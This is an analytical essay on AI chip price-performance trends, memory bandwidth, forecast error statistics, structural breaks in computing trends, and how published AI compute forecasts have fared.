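Rental prices for AI chips kept fluctuating. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the trading platform Ornn listed the H100 at $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22 percent in a month. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that by late November suppliers had unsold servers and rental rates were falling.

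These prices come from different markets, so they don't form one series. SemiAnalysis tracks negotiated contracts, which account for most of the business, while many other indices use advertised rates for short-notice rentals. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the median advertised price for an H100 in mid-October was $3.53 an hour, 29 percent above the $2.74 shown by an index of actual transactions that same week.

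Ornn's September prices also show that scarcity can remove most of a new generation's advantage in speed per dollar. A B200 rented for $6.75 an hour, 2.1 times the price of an H100, and has 2.3 times the peak FP16 speed. A renter who switched got about 11 percent more peak speed per dollar, whereas a buyer who chose the closely related GB200 over an H100 in 2025 got 76 percent more peak speed per dollar. Owners of scarce chips can charge what the computing is worth to the customer, which has little to do with what the chips cost to make.

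The price of using AI can also move separately from the price of renting hardware. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that GPU rents and the price of AI tokens moved in opposite directions during 2026. A forecast of computing per dollar therefore has to specify whether the dollar is spent by a hardware buyer, a renter or an AI user. Over a year or two, changes in rental prices can easily outweigh the hardware trend.

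### Computing per joule

In 2010 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues showed that computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century, from vacuum tubes to microprocessors. This pattern is now called Koomey's law. In 2016 Koomey and Samuel Naffziger looked at the data again and found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. Over a decade, computations per joule would increase 83-fold at the old rate and 14-fold at the new one.

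Most of the slowdown came from the end of Dennard scaling, but some products still improved faster than the overall trend. AMD reported that its laptop processors became 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years. But that measure reflects typical laptop use, in which the processor is idle most of the time, while AI chips in a data centre are rarely idle.

By one measure, AI chips seem to have escaped the slowdown. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 operations per joule grew 55.4 percent a year for Nvidia's fastest GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025. At that rate, efficiency doubles every 1.57 years, which happens to match Koomey's original figure.

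Efficiency doubled faster than once every 2.6 years mostly because of changes that Nvidia can't repeat. Between the first of these chips and the last, it rose about a thousandfold, or ten doublings in 18 years. Native FP16 arithmetic and Tensor Cores together accounted for three of those doublings. The other seven average out to one about every 2.6 years, the same as Koomey's later rate.

The next table shows the recent chips. Its power column lists thermal design power, the heat that the cooling system must be able to remove.

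| GPU | FP16 operations per second | Power | Operations per joule | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 19 trillion | 250 W | 0.08 trillion | 0.73 TB/s | 26 |
| V100 (2017) | 125 trillion | 300 W | 0.42 trillion | 0.9 TB/s | 139 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 trillion | 400 W | 0.78 trillion | 2.0 TB/s | 153 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 trillion | 700 W | 1.4 trillion | 3.35 TB/s | 295 |
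| B200 (2024) | 2,250 trillion | 1,000 W | 2.3 trillion | 8 TB/s | 281 |
| B300 (2025) | 2,250 trillion | 1,100 W | 2.0 trillion | 8 TB/s | 281 |

From the V100 to the B200, energy efficiency doubled every 2.9 years. The B300 is slightly less efficient than the B200 in FP16 but more efficient in FP4. Each GPU now uses more than three times as much power as in 2017, so much of the gain in speed came from using more power. A data centre with a fixed power supply has to run fewer of the newer chips, so its total speed rises only as much as efficiency does.

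### When a model waits for memory

The last column of the table divides speed by memory bandwidth, which gives the number of operations a chip can perform in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. If a program performs fewer operations than this on each byte, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time.

The memory bandwidth of Nvidia's fastest GPU of each year grew 29.6 percent a year from 2007 to 2025, while FP16 speed grew 68.7 percent. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the ratio of FP16 speed to bandwidth rose 30.2 percent a year, doubling every 2.6 years. Bandwidth per dollar grew only 5.6 percent a year, and at that rate it would take nearly 13 years to double.

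Much of the rise in the ratio came from the introduction of Tensor Cores, which made the V100 more than six times as fast as the P100 and raised the ratio fivefold in a year. The ratio only doubled in the eight years from the V100 to the B300, and it has not risen since the H100 because Nvidia gave the Blackwell chips much faster memory. Anyone who extends the 30 percent annual growth forward is assuming another jump like the one from Tensor Cores.

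The present ratio is already high enough to leave most of a chip idle. For example, a language model with 30 billion parameters in a 16-bit format fills 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. To produce one token, the chip reads every parameter and uses it for one multiplication and one addition.

reading time = 60 GB / 3,350 GB per second = 18 milliseconds

arithmetic time = 60 billion operations / 989 trillion per second = 0.06 milliseconds

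The arithmetic units are busy about one three-hundredth of the time. Memory bandwidth alone limits the chip to about 56 tokens a second, so a chip with ten times the FLOP/s and the same memory would produce tokens no faster.

Operators get round this by serving many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to every user's request, so with about 295 requests the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. A P100 would need only 26. But the chip also has to store intermediate results for the earlier text in each conversation, and users can't share these. If each conversation needs one gigabyte, the H100 has room for 20. Reading all 80 gigabytes for each round of tokens takes 24 milliseconds, so the chip produces about 840 tokens a second and its arithmetic units work only 5 percent of the time.

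The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second. It has room for 81 of these conversations and produces about 2,750 tokens a second, more than three times as many as the H100. Measures based on FLOP/s miss this difference, but rental prices reflected it. In September, renters paid 39 percent more for the H200.

The size of this advantage depends on the model, and operators often spread large models over many chips. Still, memory is often the better guide to how much capacity there is for running models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* uses the supply of high-bandwidth memory to estimate that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier AI agents at once.

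Memory bandwidth limits training less. A training run processes thousands of tokens together, so the chip uses each parameter in many calculations every time it reads it from memory. Memory bandwidth still limits the steps that do little arithmetic on each number, and chips also spend time waiting for one another.

### Peak speed and delivered speed

A chip's specifications are optimistic regardless of the program it runs. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia calculates peak rates at the boost clock, a speed the chip can hold only briefly before it exceeds its power limit. Thermal design power is often about two-thirds of the most a chip can draw, and it doesn't measure actual use either.

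We can use figures that developers publish to estimate how much of the peak a training run achieves. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta reported using 30.8 million H100-hours, or 1.1 × 10^11 seconds, so each GPU averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, 35 percent of its 16-bit peak. Meta's figure was higher, at 38 to 43 percent, probably because it measured the run while it was going well, whereas the total hours include interruptions.

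The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model the same year on H800s, which match the H100's arithmetic speed but have slower connections between chips. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.66 million GPU-hours. This also works out at about 340 trillion operations a second per GPU. But DeepSeek did most of the multiplications in FP8, for which the peak rate is twice as high, so it achieved only 17 percent of the peak. The comparison shows that a higher peak rate need not mean a higher delivered rate, though it doesn't prove that FP8 brought no gain, because the two models have very different designs and V3's needs more communication between chips.

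AI Impacts assumed in 2017 that real speed falls short of peak speed by a roughly constant factor, so both follow the same trend. Its Passmark data supported this for ordinary graphics cards. For AI chips, whether the assumption holds depends on how the analyst counts the peak. In the November 2025 round of MLPerf, a set of standard AI tests run by an industry consortium, Nvidia reported that GB300s trained Llama 3.1 405B more than four times as fast as the same number of GPUs from the H100's generation. The GB300's peak is about seven times the H100's if the analyst compares FP4 on the GB300 with FP8 on the H100, 2.3 times at FP16, and about 3.5 times in bit-operations.

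Bit-operations came closest here, which is some evidence for Epoch AI's method and its faster trend. But the comparison uses a single model, tuned by the chip's maker, and some of the gain came from better software and from linking 72 GPUs into one fast network. A developer who still trains in 16 bits would probably see a figure closer to 2.3.

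## How far can a hardware trend be extrapolated, and with what error?

In one 38-year record, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39 percent a year. At that rate it would fall another 148-fold in ten years. Judging by similar forecasts for dozens of other technologies, this one would typically be off by a factor of two to three in either direction. That error is small compared with a 148-fold change, but the estimate assumes that the trend continues. Several computing trends have broken, and the forecasts that relied on them missed by much more.

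### How errors grow with the forecast horizon

The simplest way to extrapolate is to fit a straight line to past values on a logarithmic graph and extend it. This means assuming that departures from the line are temporary, so that if chips are unusually expensive this year, their price will soon return to the line.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, drop that assumption. They use a random walk with drift:

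log cost next year = log cost this year + drift + shock.

The drift is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, and it is negative for a technology that gets cheaper. The shock is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation K. A factory fire can raise the cost or a new process can lower it, and the next year's change starts from the new level. The cost does not tend to return to its earlier trend, so shocks accumulate and the forecast becomes less certain with each additional year.

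Farmer and Lafond forecast by applying the average past rate of change to the latest cost. Because the yearly changes add up to the total change, this average depends only on the first and last costs in the record. For AI computing per dollar between 2023 and 2025, their method would use the 40 percent annual growth from the first quarter to the last, rather than the 49 percent from the fitted line.

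The expected error follows from a short formula:

mean squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The error is the difference between the logarithms of the actual and the forecast cost. Here τ is the forecast horizon in years, and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. In the last bracket, the τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from estimating the drift, since an error in the estimated rate accumulates over the forecast horizon. The fraction corrects for K also being an estimate. It is close to 1 for a long record but equals 2 with five yearly changes.

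The transistor record has a drift of −0.50, a K of 0.24 and 37 yearly changes. Ten years ahead, the logarithm of cost should fall by 5, and e^5 is 148. The mean squared error is

0.24² × 36/34 × (10 + 100/37) = 0.77.

Its square root is 0.88, so the typical error factor is e^0.88, or 2.4. The fall in cost should therefore lie between 62-fold and 360-fold about two times in three. With only five yearly changes of data, and the same drift and K, the typical error factor would be 6.4 and the range would be 23-fold to 950-fold.

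| Years ahead | Median fall in cost | Typical error factor, 37 yearly changes | The same, if shocks persist (θ = 0.63, explained below) | Typical error factor, 5 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12-fold | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 148-fold | 2.4 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 3.9 | 6.4 | 30 |

When the record is shorter than the forecast horizon, most of the error comes from uncertainty about the drift. The two terms in the bracket are equal when the horizon equals the length of the record.

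### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting from past dates. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels, hard disks, beer and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each possible starting year, they used only the preceding six years of data to forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

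The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The likely reason is that shocks persist. A year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another one, a pattern that statisticians call autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond added it to the model:

change in log cost = drift + this year's shock + θ × last year's shock.

With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual errors at nearly every horizon. Using this value raises the typical error factor for the ten-year transistor forecast from 2.4 to about 3.3.

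That factor may be too large for transistors. When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ from each technology's own record, the average was only about 0.25. The transistor's was 0.19, which would give a factor of 2.8. But most of the records are too short for a reliable estimate, and only the earlier, higher value of θ reproduced the errors that forecasters would have made.

Transistor costs also fell unusually steadily for a technology that improved so fast. Across the 53 technologies, K rises with the rate of improvement, and the fitted line implies a K of 0.40 for a technology that improves as fast as the transistor. DRAM improved at nearly the same rate as the transistor but had a K of 0.38, so a ten-year DRAM forecast is typically off by a factor of 4.1, even without autocorrelation.

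Forecast errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record from four yearly changes to 16, roughly as they would if each technology's drift were constant. A forecaster who discards data on older chips to focus on recent progress therefore needs a specific reason to think the drift has changed.

The test probably makes forecasts look more accurate than they are, for two reasons. First, Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies using each complete record, including the years to be forecast. A technology that improved at first and then got more expensive could fail that selection, as nuclear electricity would have, and its bad forecasts would be left out of the results. Second, few records were long enough to test forecasts more than 11 years ahead, and in those that were, progress tended to be slower than forecast.

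### Errors from choosing the wrong measure

A forecaster can make a larger error than the statistical one by choosing the wrong data to extrapolate. In Dally's graph, the operation rates that Nvidia advertised double every 1.0 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a doubling time of 1.43 years for the FP16 speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips, and Epoch AI found 2.3 years for FP16 across many companies' chips. Over ten years, these rates give about 1,000-fold, 127-fold and 20-fold growth.

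The highest figure is 50 times the lowest, whereas the top of the range for the transistor forecast is six times the bottom, or 11 times with autocorrelation. The comparison is only illustrative, since the three doubling times describe different quantities, none of which is the cost of a transistor. All three trends could continue at once. But someone who extrapolates Dally's graph to predict how fast chips will do 16-bit arithmetic will probably make a larger error than ten years of ordinary shocks would explain.

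### Time, production or investment

Farmer and Lafond's model contains nothing but the calendar, although years don't make chips cheaper by themselves. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, proposed that cost depends on how many units manufacturers have made so far:

cost = constant × (cumulative production)^(−w).

Under Wright's law, every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage. For transistors the exponent w is 0.849, so each doubling cuts the cost by 44 percent. People often explain this as learning by doing.

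In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared Wright's law with a steady exponential fall in cost over time and four other rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, and the steady exponential fall was a close second. A rule that combined time with cumulative production fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so erratic that they dropped it from the comparison. When two predictors rise together, the data can't show how much each contributes, so a formula that gets the split wrong may still fit the past data.

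Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison on 51 technologies with the random-walk method. They gave Wright's law a large advantage by using actual future production, which no real forecaster knows, but its errors were nearly the same as those of forecasts based on time alone. For transistors, the yearly shocks left unexplained had a standard deviation of 0.226 under Wright's law and 0.240 under the time-based method. For hard disks, the figures were 0.364 under Wright's law and 0.314 under the time-based method.

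The near tie arises because Wright's law predicts a steady fall in cost over time when production grows steadily. Cumulative production of transistors grew by about 79 percent a year, or 0.582 in natural logarithms, and a running total is smoother than yearly output. Multiplying 0.582 by the Wright's law exponent of 0.849 gives 0.49, almost exactly the yearly rate at which the logarithm of cost fell.

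The two laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes. If the growth rate of cumulative transistor production halved, to 0.291 a year, the cost would fall about 12-fold over ten years if production causes the decline, and about 148-fold if it doesn't. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established the causal link. Lower prices also increase sales, so the cause may run the other way, and they cite other studies in which technologies improved a great deal before anyone made them in quantity. Production might also lower costs indirectly, because firms that expect to sell more have more reason to pay for research.

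The evaluator METR found that the length of the coding tasks AI can complete was growing exponentially, and extended that trend by date. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will take over programming, instead makes progress depend on computing power and research labour. According to the paper, shortages of chips, money, skilled people or energy might slow the growth of those inputs, and AI might speed up the research.

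One critic answered that the same approach would have failed for semiconductors in 1990. The critic plotted chip progress against the industry's annual revenue and investment and found a poor fit. Cumulative investment fit notably better, and calendar year slightly better still. The critic agreed that a collapse in investment would break the trend. Another participant asked why a moderate change in investment wouldn't then bend it. The critic replied that some things get harder as a technology advances while others get easier, and that these effects roughly cancel unless one is very large.

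The chip plot is weak evidence that time is the better predictor. An AI system produced it, and it covered only one industry. It also tested how well each line fitted past data rather than how well it forecast. Investment grew fairly steadily for decades, so its effect is hard to separate from that of time, as with cumulative production. The fit stopped at 2010, and the critic thought cumulative investment would probably do better than time after that date, though perhaps only because firms cut investment when Moore's law faltered.

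The disagreement has a modest effect on a ten-year forecast. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, the transistor count would rise 14-fold in ten years if research effort stopped growing altogether, and 32-fold if effort kept growing. The difference is a factor of 2.3, about the size of one typical error in the transistor forecast. Extrapolating from time alone is therefore reasonable for a decade of ordinary conditions, and it avoids having to forecast investment as well. But it can't predict the effect of a subsidy, an export ban or a collapse in AI spending.

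### When the trend breaks

A structural break is a lasting change in the drift. Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks separately, but their data contain several, so the forecast errors they measured partly reflect them. They concluded that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That seems right for the average technology, but computing hardware has had some severe breaks.

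DRAM's drift of −0.45 implies a 90-fold fall in cost over ten years. AI Impacts found that after 2010 the price fell at a rate closer to tenfold in 14 years, or about fivefold in ten. A forecaster who applied the old rate in 2010 would have predicted a price too low by a factor of 17. With autocorrelation, the typical error factor for that forecast is 6.6. The price should exceed the forecast by this much about one time in 15, so the error is within the range the method allows.

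The transistor forecast would have done much worse. For companies that buy from foundries, the cost per transistor has been roughly flat since the early 2010s. A forecaster who applied the transistor figures in 2012 would have expected a 148-fold fall by 2022 and put the chance of no fall at less than one in a thousand. Manufacturers' own costs may have kept falling for a while, but even at 20 percent a year, the slow end of Flamm's historical range, the fall would have been only ninefold. The error range was based on decades in which shrinking a transistor reliably made it cheaper, so it did not account for the possibility that this would stop.

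The clock-speed trend broke more abruptly, around 2004, when Dennard scaling ended. Rieber points out in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his long-range forecasts, did not foresee the break. In a 2005 book, he took his clock-speed trend for 2001 to 2016 from the 2002 industry roadmap, and real speeds fell far short of it. The experts who wrote the roadmap knew the technology as well as anyone, but they did not foresee the break either.

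Some breaks in a trend have causes outside the technology. Hard disks had been getting cheaper for about 30 years when floods in Thailand closed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose and were still comparatively flat when Rieber wrote about them. A line fitted to the earlier data would have predicted a quick return to the old prices.

Trends can also break upwards. Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated the inflation-adjusted cost of computing from hand calculation to the machines of 2006. His rates are changes in the natural logarithm, so 69 percent a year means computing per dollar doubles every year.

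| Period | Fall in the cost of computing (logarithmic rate per year) | Doubling time for computing per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | No clear trend |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

In 1985, someone who extended the previous decade's rate would have forecast a ninefold improvement by 1995. Nordhaus's rate for the next decade implies an improvement of about 1,700-fold. Even extending the longer trend since 1945 would have given only about 40-fold. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period before 1985, so it's hard to see how anyone could have known it was about to end.

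*U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the fall in microprocessor prices accelerated again in the mid-1990s, to more than 90 percent a year, as manufacturers moved from a three-year product cycle to a two-year one. This is apparently also a logarithmic rate, at which prices more than halve each year. The cause of this break was visible at the time, so an analyst who followed manufacturers' plans had some chance of noticing it before it showed clearly in a long price series.

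### Faster than exponential?

If progress has sped up over the long run, a straight line on a logarithmic graph may be the wrong shape. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, examined six long series, five of which began in the nineteenth century. The series covered data storage, data transmission and calculation, each measured with and without cost, and included only machines that set a new record. In all six, a doubling time that became shorter over time fitted significantly better than a constant one.

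They first fitted a hyperbola, in which the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year. Suppose it is two years today and shrinks by 0.05 years annually. After ten years, performance has grown 54-fold, compared with 32-fold if the doubling time had stayed at two years. Ordinary shocks could hide a gap of that size. After 30 years, performance has grown 220-million-fold instead of 33,000-fold. After 40 years, the doubling time reaches zero and performance becomes infinite, which is physically impossible, so a hyperbolic trend must eventually break.

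Nagy and colleagues also fitted two alternatives to the hyperbola: a pair of straight lines with a break between them, and Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. All the curves ran close together through the historical data and then diverged widely. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the two straight lines did better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to establish which model was better.

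These explanations lead to different forecasts. If progress accelerates smoothly, future doubling times should be shorter than today's. If there was one break in the 1940s, as Nordhaus estimated, then growth has settled at a faster rate, and the slow years before the break are no guide to the next decade. The recent record favours the second view, or something less optimistic. Computing per dollar was doubling in about a year at the end of Nordhaus's data, whereas the best long-run figure for AI chips in a fixed 16-bit format is now about two years. The machines and measures differ, but there's no sign of the continued acceleration that a hyperbola requires.

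### S-curves and Kurzweil's five technologies

A single technology usually improves along an S-curve, whose early part looks like an exponential. Ho and colleagues estimate that chips could become 207 times as energy-efficient as the H100. Suppose efficiency rises from the H100's level towards that ceiling along a standard S-curve, at first doubling every 2.7 years. After 12 years it has reached a tenth of the ceiling, but its growth rate has fallen by only a tenth. Less than nine years later, the growth rate has halved. A forecaster who looked only at the trend would see nothing unusual for more than a decade, so the limit has to be estimated from physics.

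Kurzweil expects the industry to keep getting past such limits by switching technologies. His best-known graph shows calculations per second per $1,000 since 1900, across five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), the investor Steve Jurvetson adds that the people who built these machines did not know they were following a curve, and that the Great Depression and the world wars did not meaningfully affect it.

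Nordhaus's data contradict the last point. He found almost no trend before 1945 and very fast progress afterwards, with the most likely break in 1944. His figures for early machines are rough, since estimates of a single machine's performance can differ by a factor of three. An error of that size is far too small to hide exponential growth at the post-war rate, which would have raised computing per dollar about 90-fold in ten years.

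The graph also has a selection problem. Kurzweil chose the machines and divided them into technologies after he knew how computing had developed. Jurvetson himself warned Nagy and colleagues that an analyst can support almost any conclusion by choosing the segments, and called this "Too tempting a source of bias." Computing is famous for its long growth partly because new technologies replaced the old ones, and nobody draws a comparable graph for a technology that reached its limit and had no successor.

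Even taken at face value, five technologies provide only four handovers. If we knew only that all four had succeeded, we could estimate the chance of further successes with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. This gives a 5/6 chance that the next handover succeeds and a 5/7 chance that the next two both do. The real chances are probably lower, because the case was selected for its success.

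Kurzweil uses the word "exponential" loosely, which makes his claim hard to test. When Tuomi disputed the evidence for steady exponential growth, Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, two of his own computers could not have existed. One dated from 1967 and cost several million dollars, and the other was a recent machine that was 4,000 times as fast and cost $2,000. As Rieber notes, Tuomi had not said that growth was linear. Two computers can establish an average growth rate, but they can't show whether growth was steady, because a curve that had already begun to flatten could also pass through both points.

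His forecasts have a mixed record. Around 2000 he predicted that AI would match human intelligence in the late 2020s, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* judges that this has held up well compared with what most people at the time would have said. He made the failed clock-speed projection in the same period. An aggregate such as computing per dollar is usually safer to extrapolate than a single technical feature such as clock speed, because when one source of improvement fails, engineers can find another.

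At the historical pace, CMOS chips would reach Ho and colleagues' estimated energy limit between the late 2030s and about 2050. A ten-year forecast made now ends before then, so it doesn't depend on a new technology, though the present one may not keep improving at its current rate. A thirty-year forecast at a constant rate has to assume that a sixth technology will successfully replace the present one, which would be the fifth such handover.

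## How do AI compute forecasts use hardware trends, and how have they fared?

Most forecasts of AI compute multiply expected spending on chips by the amount of computing each dollar will buy. Forecasters use hardware trends only to estimate the second number. They have usually estimated it to within a factor of about two over five years, and have made larger errors about spending and software.

### Spending times price-performance

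The relation is true by definition:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance.

Each term is a factor, so 1.5 means a rise of 50 percent.

Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $38.5 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024 and $60.1 billion a year later, in 2025 dollars, which is an increase by a factor of 1.56. The bit-operations per second that a dollar bought rose by a factor of 1.8. Compute sold therefore rose by a factor of 2.8 (1.56 × 1.8), from the equivalent of 1.9 million H100s to 5.4 million.

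| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Compute sold | Share of growth due to spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 to Q4 2024 | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.6-fold | 71% |
| Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 1.56-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 43% |
| Q1 2023 to Q4 2025 | 16-fold | 2.5-fold | 40-fold | 75% |

Measured in logarithms, as in the last column, spending accounted for three-quarters of the growth in compute sold over the whole period. Price-performance contributed more in 2025 because buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, though some of the gain in price-performance came from fast 4-bit arithmetic. If the GB300 is counted at its FP16 rate, compute sold rose 2.3-fold that year instead of 2.8-fold.

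The same arithmetic works for training runs. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.43-fold annual growth in compute per dollar. At that rate, compute per dollar doubles every 1.9 years, close to the two-year figure for 16-bit AI chips.

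The two factors aren't always independent. If chipmakers are already producing all they can, extra spending raises prices, so each dollar buys less compute. Something like this happened between October 2025 and March 2026, when the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38 percent.

### Four forecasts

Ajeya Cotra (2020) and Tom Davidson (2023) made their forecasts at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders submitted *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) to an essay contest that Open Philanthropy ran. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published a compute forecast alongside its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025.

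| Forecast | Measure | Assumption about hardware | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Operations per dollar | Steady growth up to a ceiling | 2.5 years |
| Davidson | Operations per dollar | About five doublings for each doubling of cumulative research | Depends on research |
| *AI 2027* | H100-equivalents worldwide | 1.35-fold a year from better chips, 1.65-fold from more chips | 2.3 years for better chips, 10 months in total |
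| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Cost and energy efficiency | At most about 100-fold in 15 years | 2.3 years at the fastest |

#### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She first estimated the compute such a system might need from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. She then projected how much compute a developer could buy by multiplying spending by operations per dollar.

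She started from about 10^17 operations per dollar in 2020, a figure that allows for chips running below their peak speed. Doubling every 2.5 years gives 4 × 10^17 in 2025. She expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion by then, so it would use about 4 × 10^26 operations.

The forecast was close. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run as of about mid-2026, at roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, though developers don't disclose every run and larger ones may exist. But Cotra had overestimated both the price of compute and the spending on the largest run, and these errors partly cancelled. An H100 that averages 340 trillion operations a second, as Meta's did when it trained Llama 3.1, and rents for $1.70 an hour delivers about 7 × 10^17 operations per dollar, almost twice as many as Cotra had forecast. At that rent, Grok 4's training would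 have cost about $700 million instead of the forecast $1 billion.

Cotra corrected part of the hardware error herself in a 2022 update. She raised her estimate for 2020 because she had based it on the V100 just before the much better A100 reached the market. Her growth rate was also a little low, since FP16 speed per dollar for Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled about every 2.0 years. Her ceiling is still untested. It was several orders of magnitude above the 2020 level, too high to affect a forecast for the 2020s or 2030s.

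Cotra's other inputs have fared worse. She assumed that after 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years, which together with cheaper hardware implies that the run's compute would grow 1.9-fold a year. Frontier training compute has been growing fivefold a year. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that for language models this compute had halved about every eight months. By 2022 Cotra had moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, mostly because she now thought that a less demanding kind of system would be enough and that it would be easier to train. The correction to hardware prices was one of the smaller reasons.

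#### Davidson's returns to research

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* replaces the fixed rate of hardware improvement with one that depends on research. In its model, operations per dollar double about five times each time the world's cumulative hardware research doubles. This agrees with Bloom and colleagues' history of the transistor count, in which the count doubled 21 or 22 times while research effort grew 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. The count therefore doubled 5.2 times for each doubling of effort.

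If cumulative research grows by 7 percent a year, hardware improves by about 35 percent a year in logarithmic terms and doubles every two years. If AI systems take over some of the research and cumulative effort grows by 14 percent a year, the doubling time falls to one year. Cotra's fixed rate can't represent this feedback, which matters a great deal to Davidson's question of how quickly AI would go from automating some work to automating nearly all of it.

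Nobody seems to have published a test of the five-doublings figure against the years since 2023, and a test would be hard so soon. Extra research can improve a chip's design within a couple of years, but TSMC needs five to seven years to develop a new node and bring it to full output. Chip firms' research budgets have probably grown faster than usual during the AI boom, so if the two-year doubling time hasn't shortened by about 2030, Davidson's figure will look too high.

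#### The *AI 2027* compute forecast

The AI Futures Project forecast total supply directly. It started with AI chips equivalent to 10 million H100s in March 2025 and expected 100 million by December 2027, or 2.25-fold growth a year. It attributed growth of 35 percent a year to better chips, nearly the same as the 36 percent that Rahman found for FP16 speed across many companies' chips.

Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures add up to about 9 million H100-equivalents sold from 2023 to March 2025, so the forecast's starting point was about right. At the forecast's growth rate of 2.25-fold a year, the total would have reached 18 million by the end of 2025. Actual cumulative sales reached 22 million measured in bit-operations, or 20 million if the GB300 is counted at its FP16 rate. Growing from 20 million to 100 million over the next two years would take 2.24-fold growth a year, almost exactly the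 rate the forecast assumed. These figures count chips sold, some of which had not yet been installed in a data centre.

The scenario predicted compute correctly but overestimated the pace of AI progress. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that, on the things it could measure, AI had advanced at very roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The project's later model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, still uses compute as a main input.

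#### "AGI by 2043"

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked whether AI could do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They multiplied the probabilities of ten necessary steps and got 0.4 percent. For the two steps that depend on hardware, they estimated a 16 percent chance that running such an AI would become cheap enough and a 46 percent chance that the world would build enough chips and power plants. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

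The 16 percent reflects a large gap between the brain and computer hardware. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second and that hardware was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient. Rental prices support a gap of that size if their estimate for the brain is right. An H100 rents for $2.35 an hour, so $25 an hour rents about eleven, with a combined FP16 peak of 10^16 operations a second, which is four to five orders of magnitude short. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to close at most two of those orders of magnitude within 15 years, mainly through chip design, because energy efficiency was approaching the physical limits of transistors.

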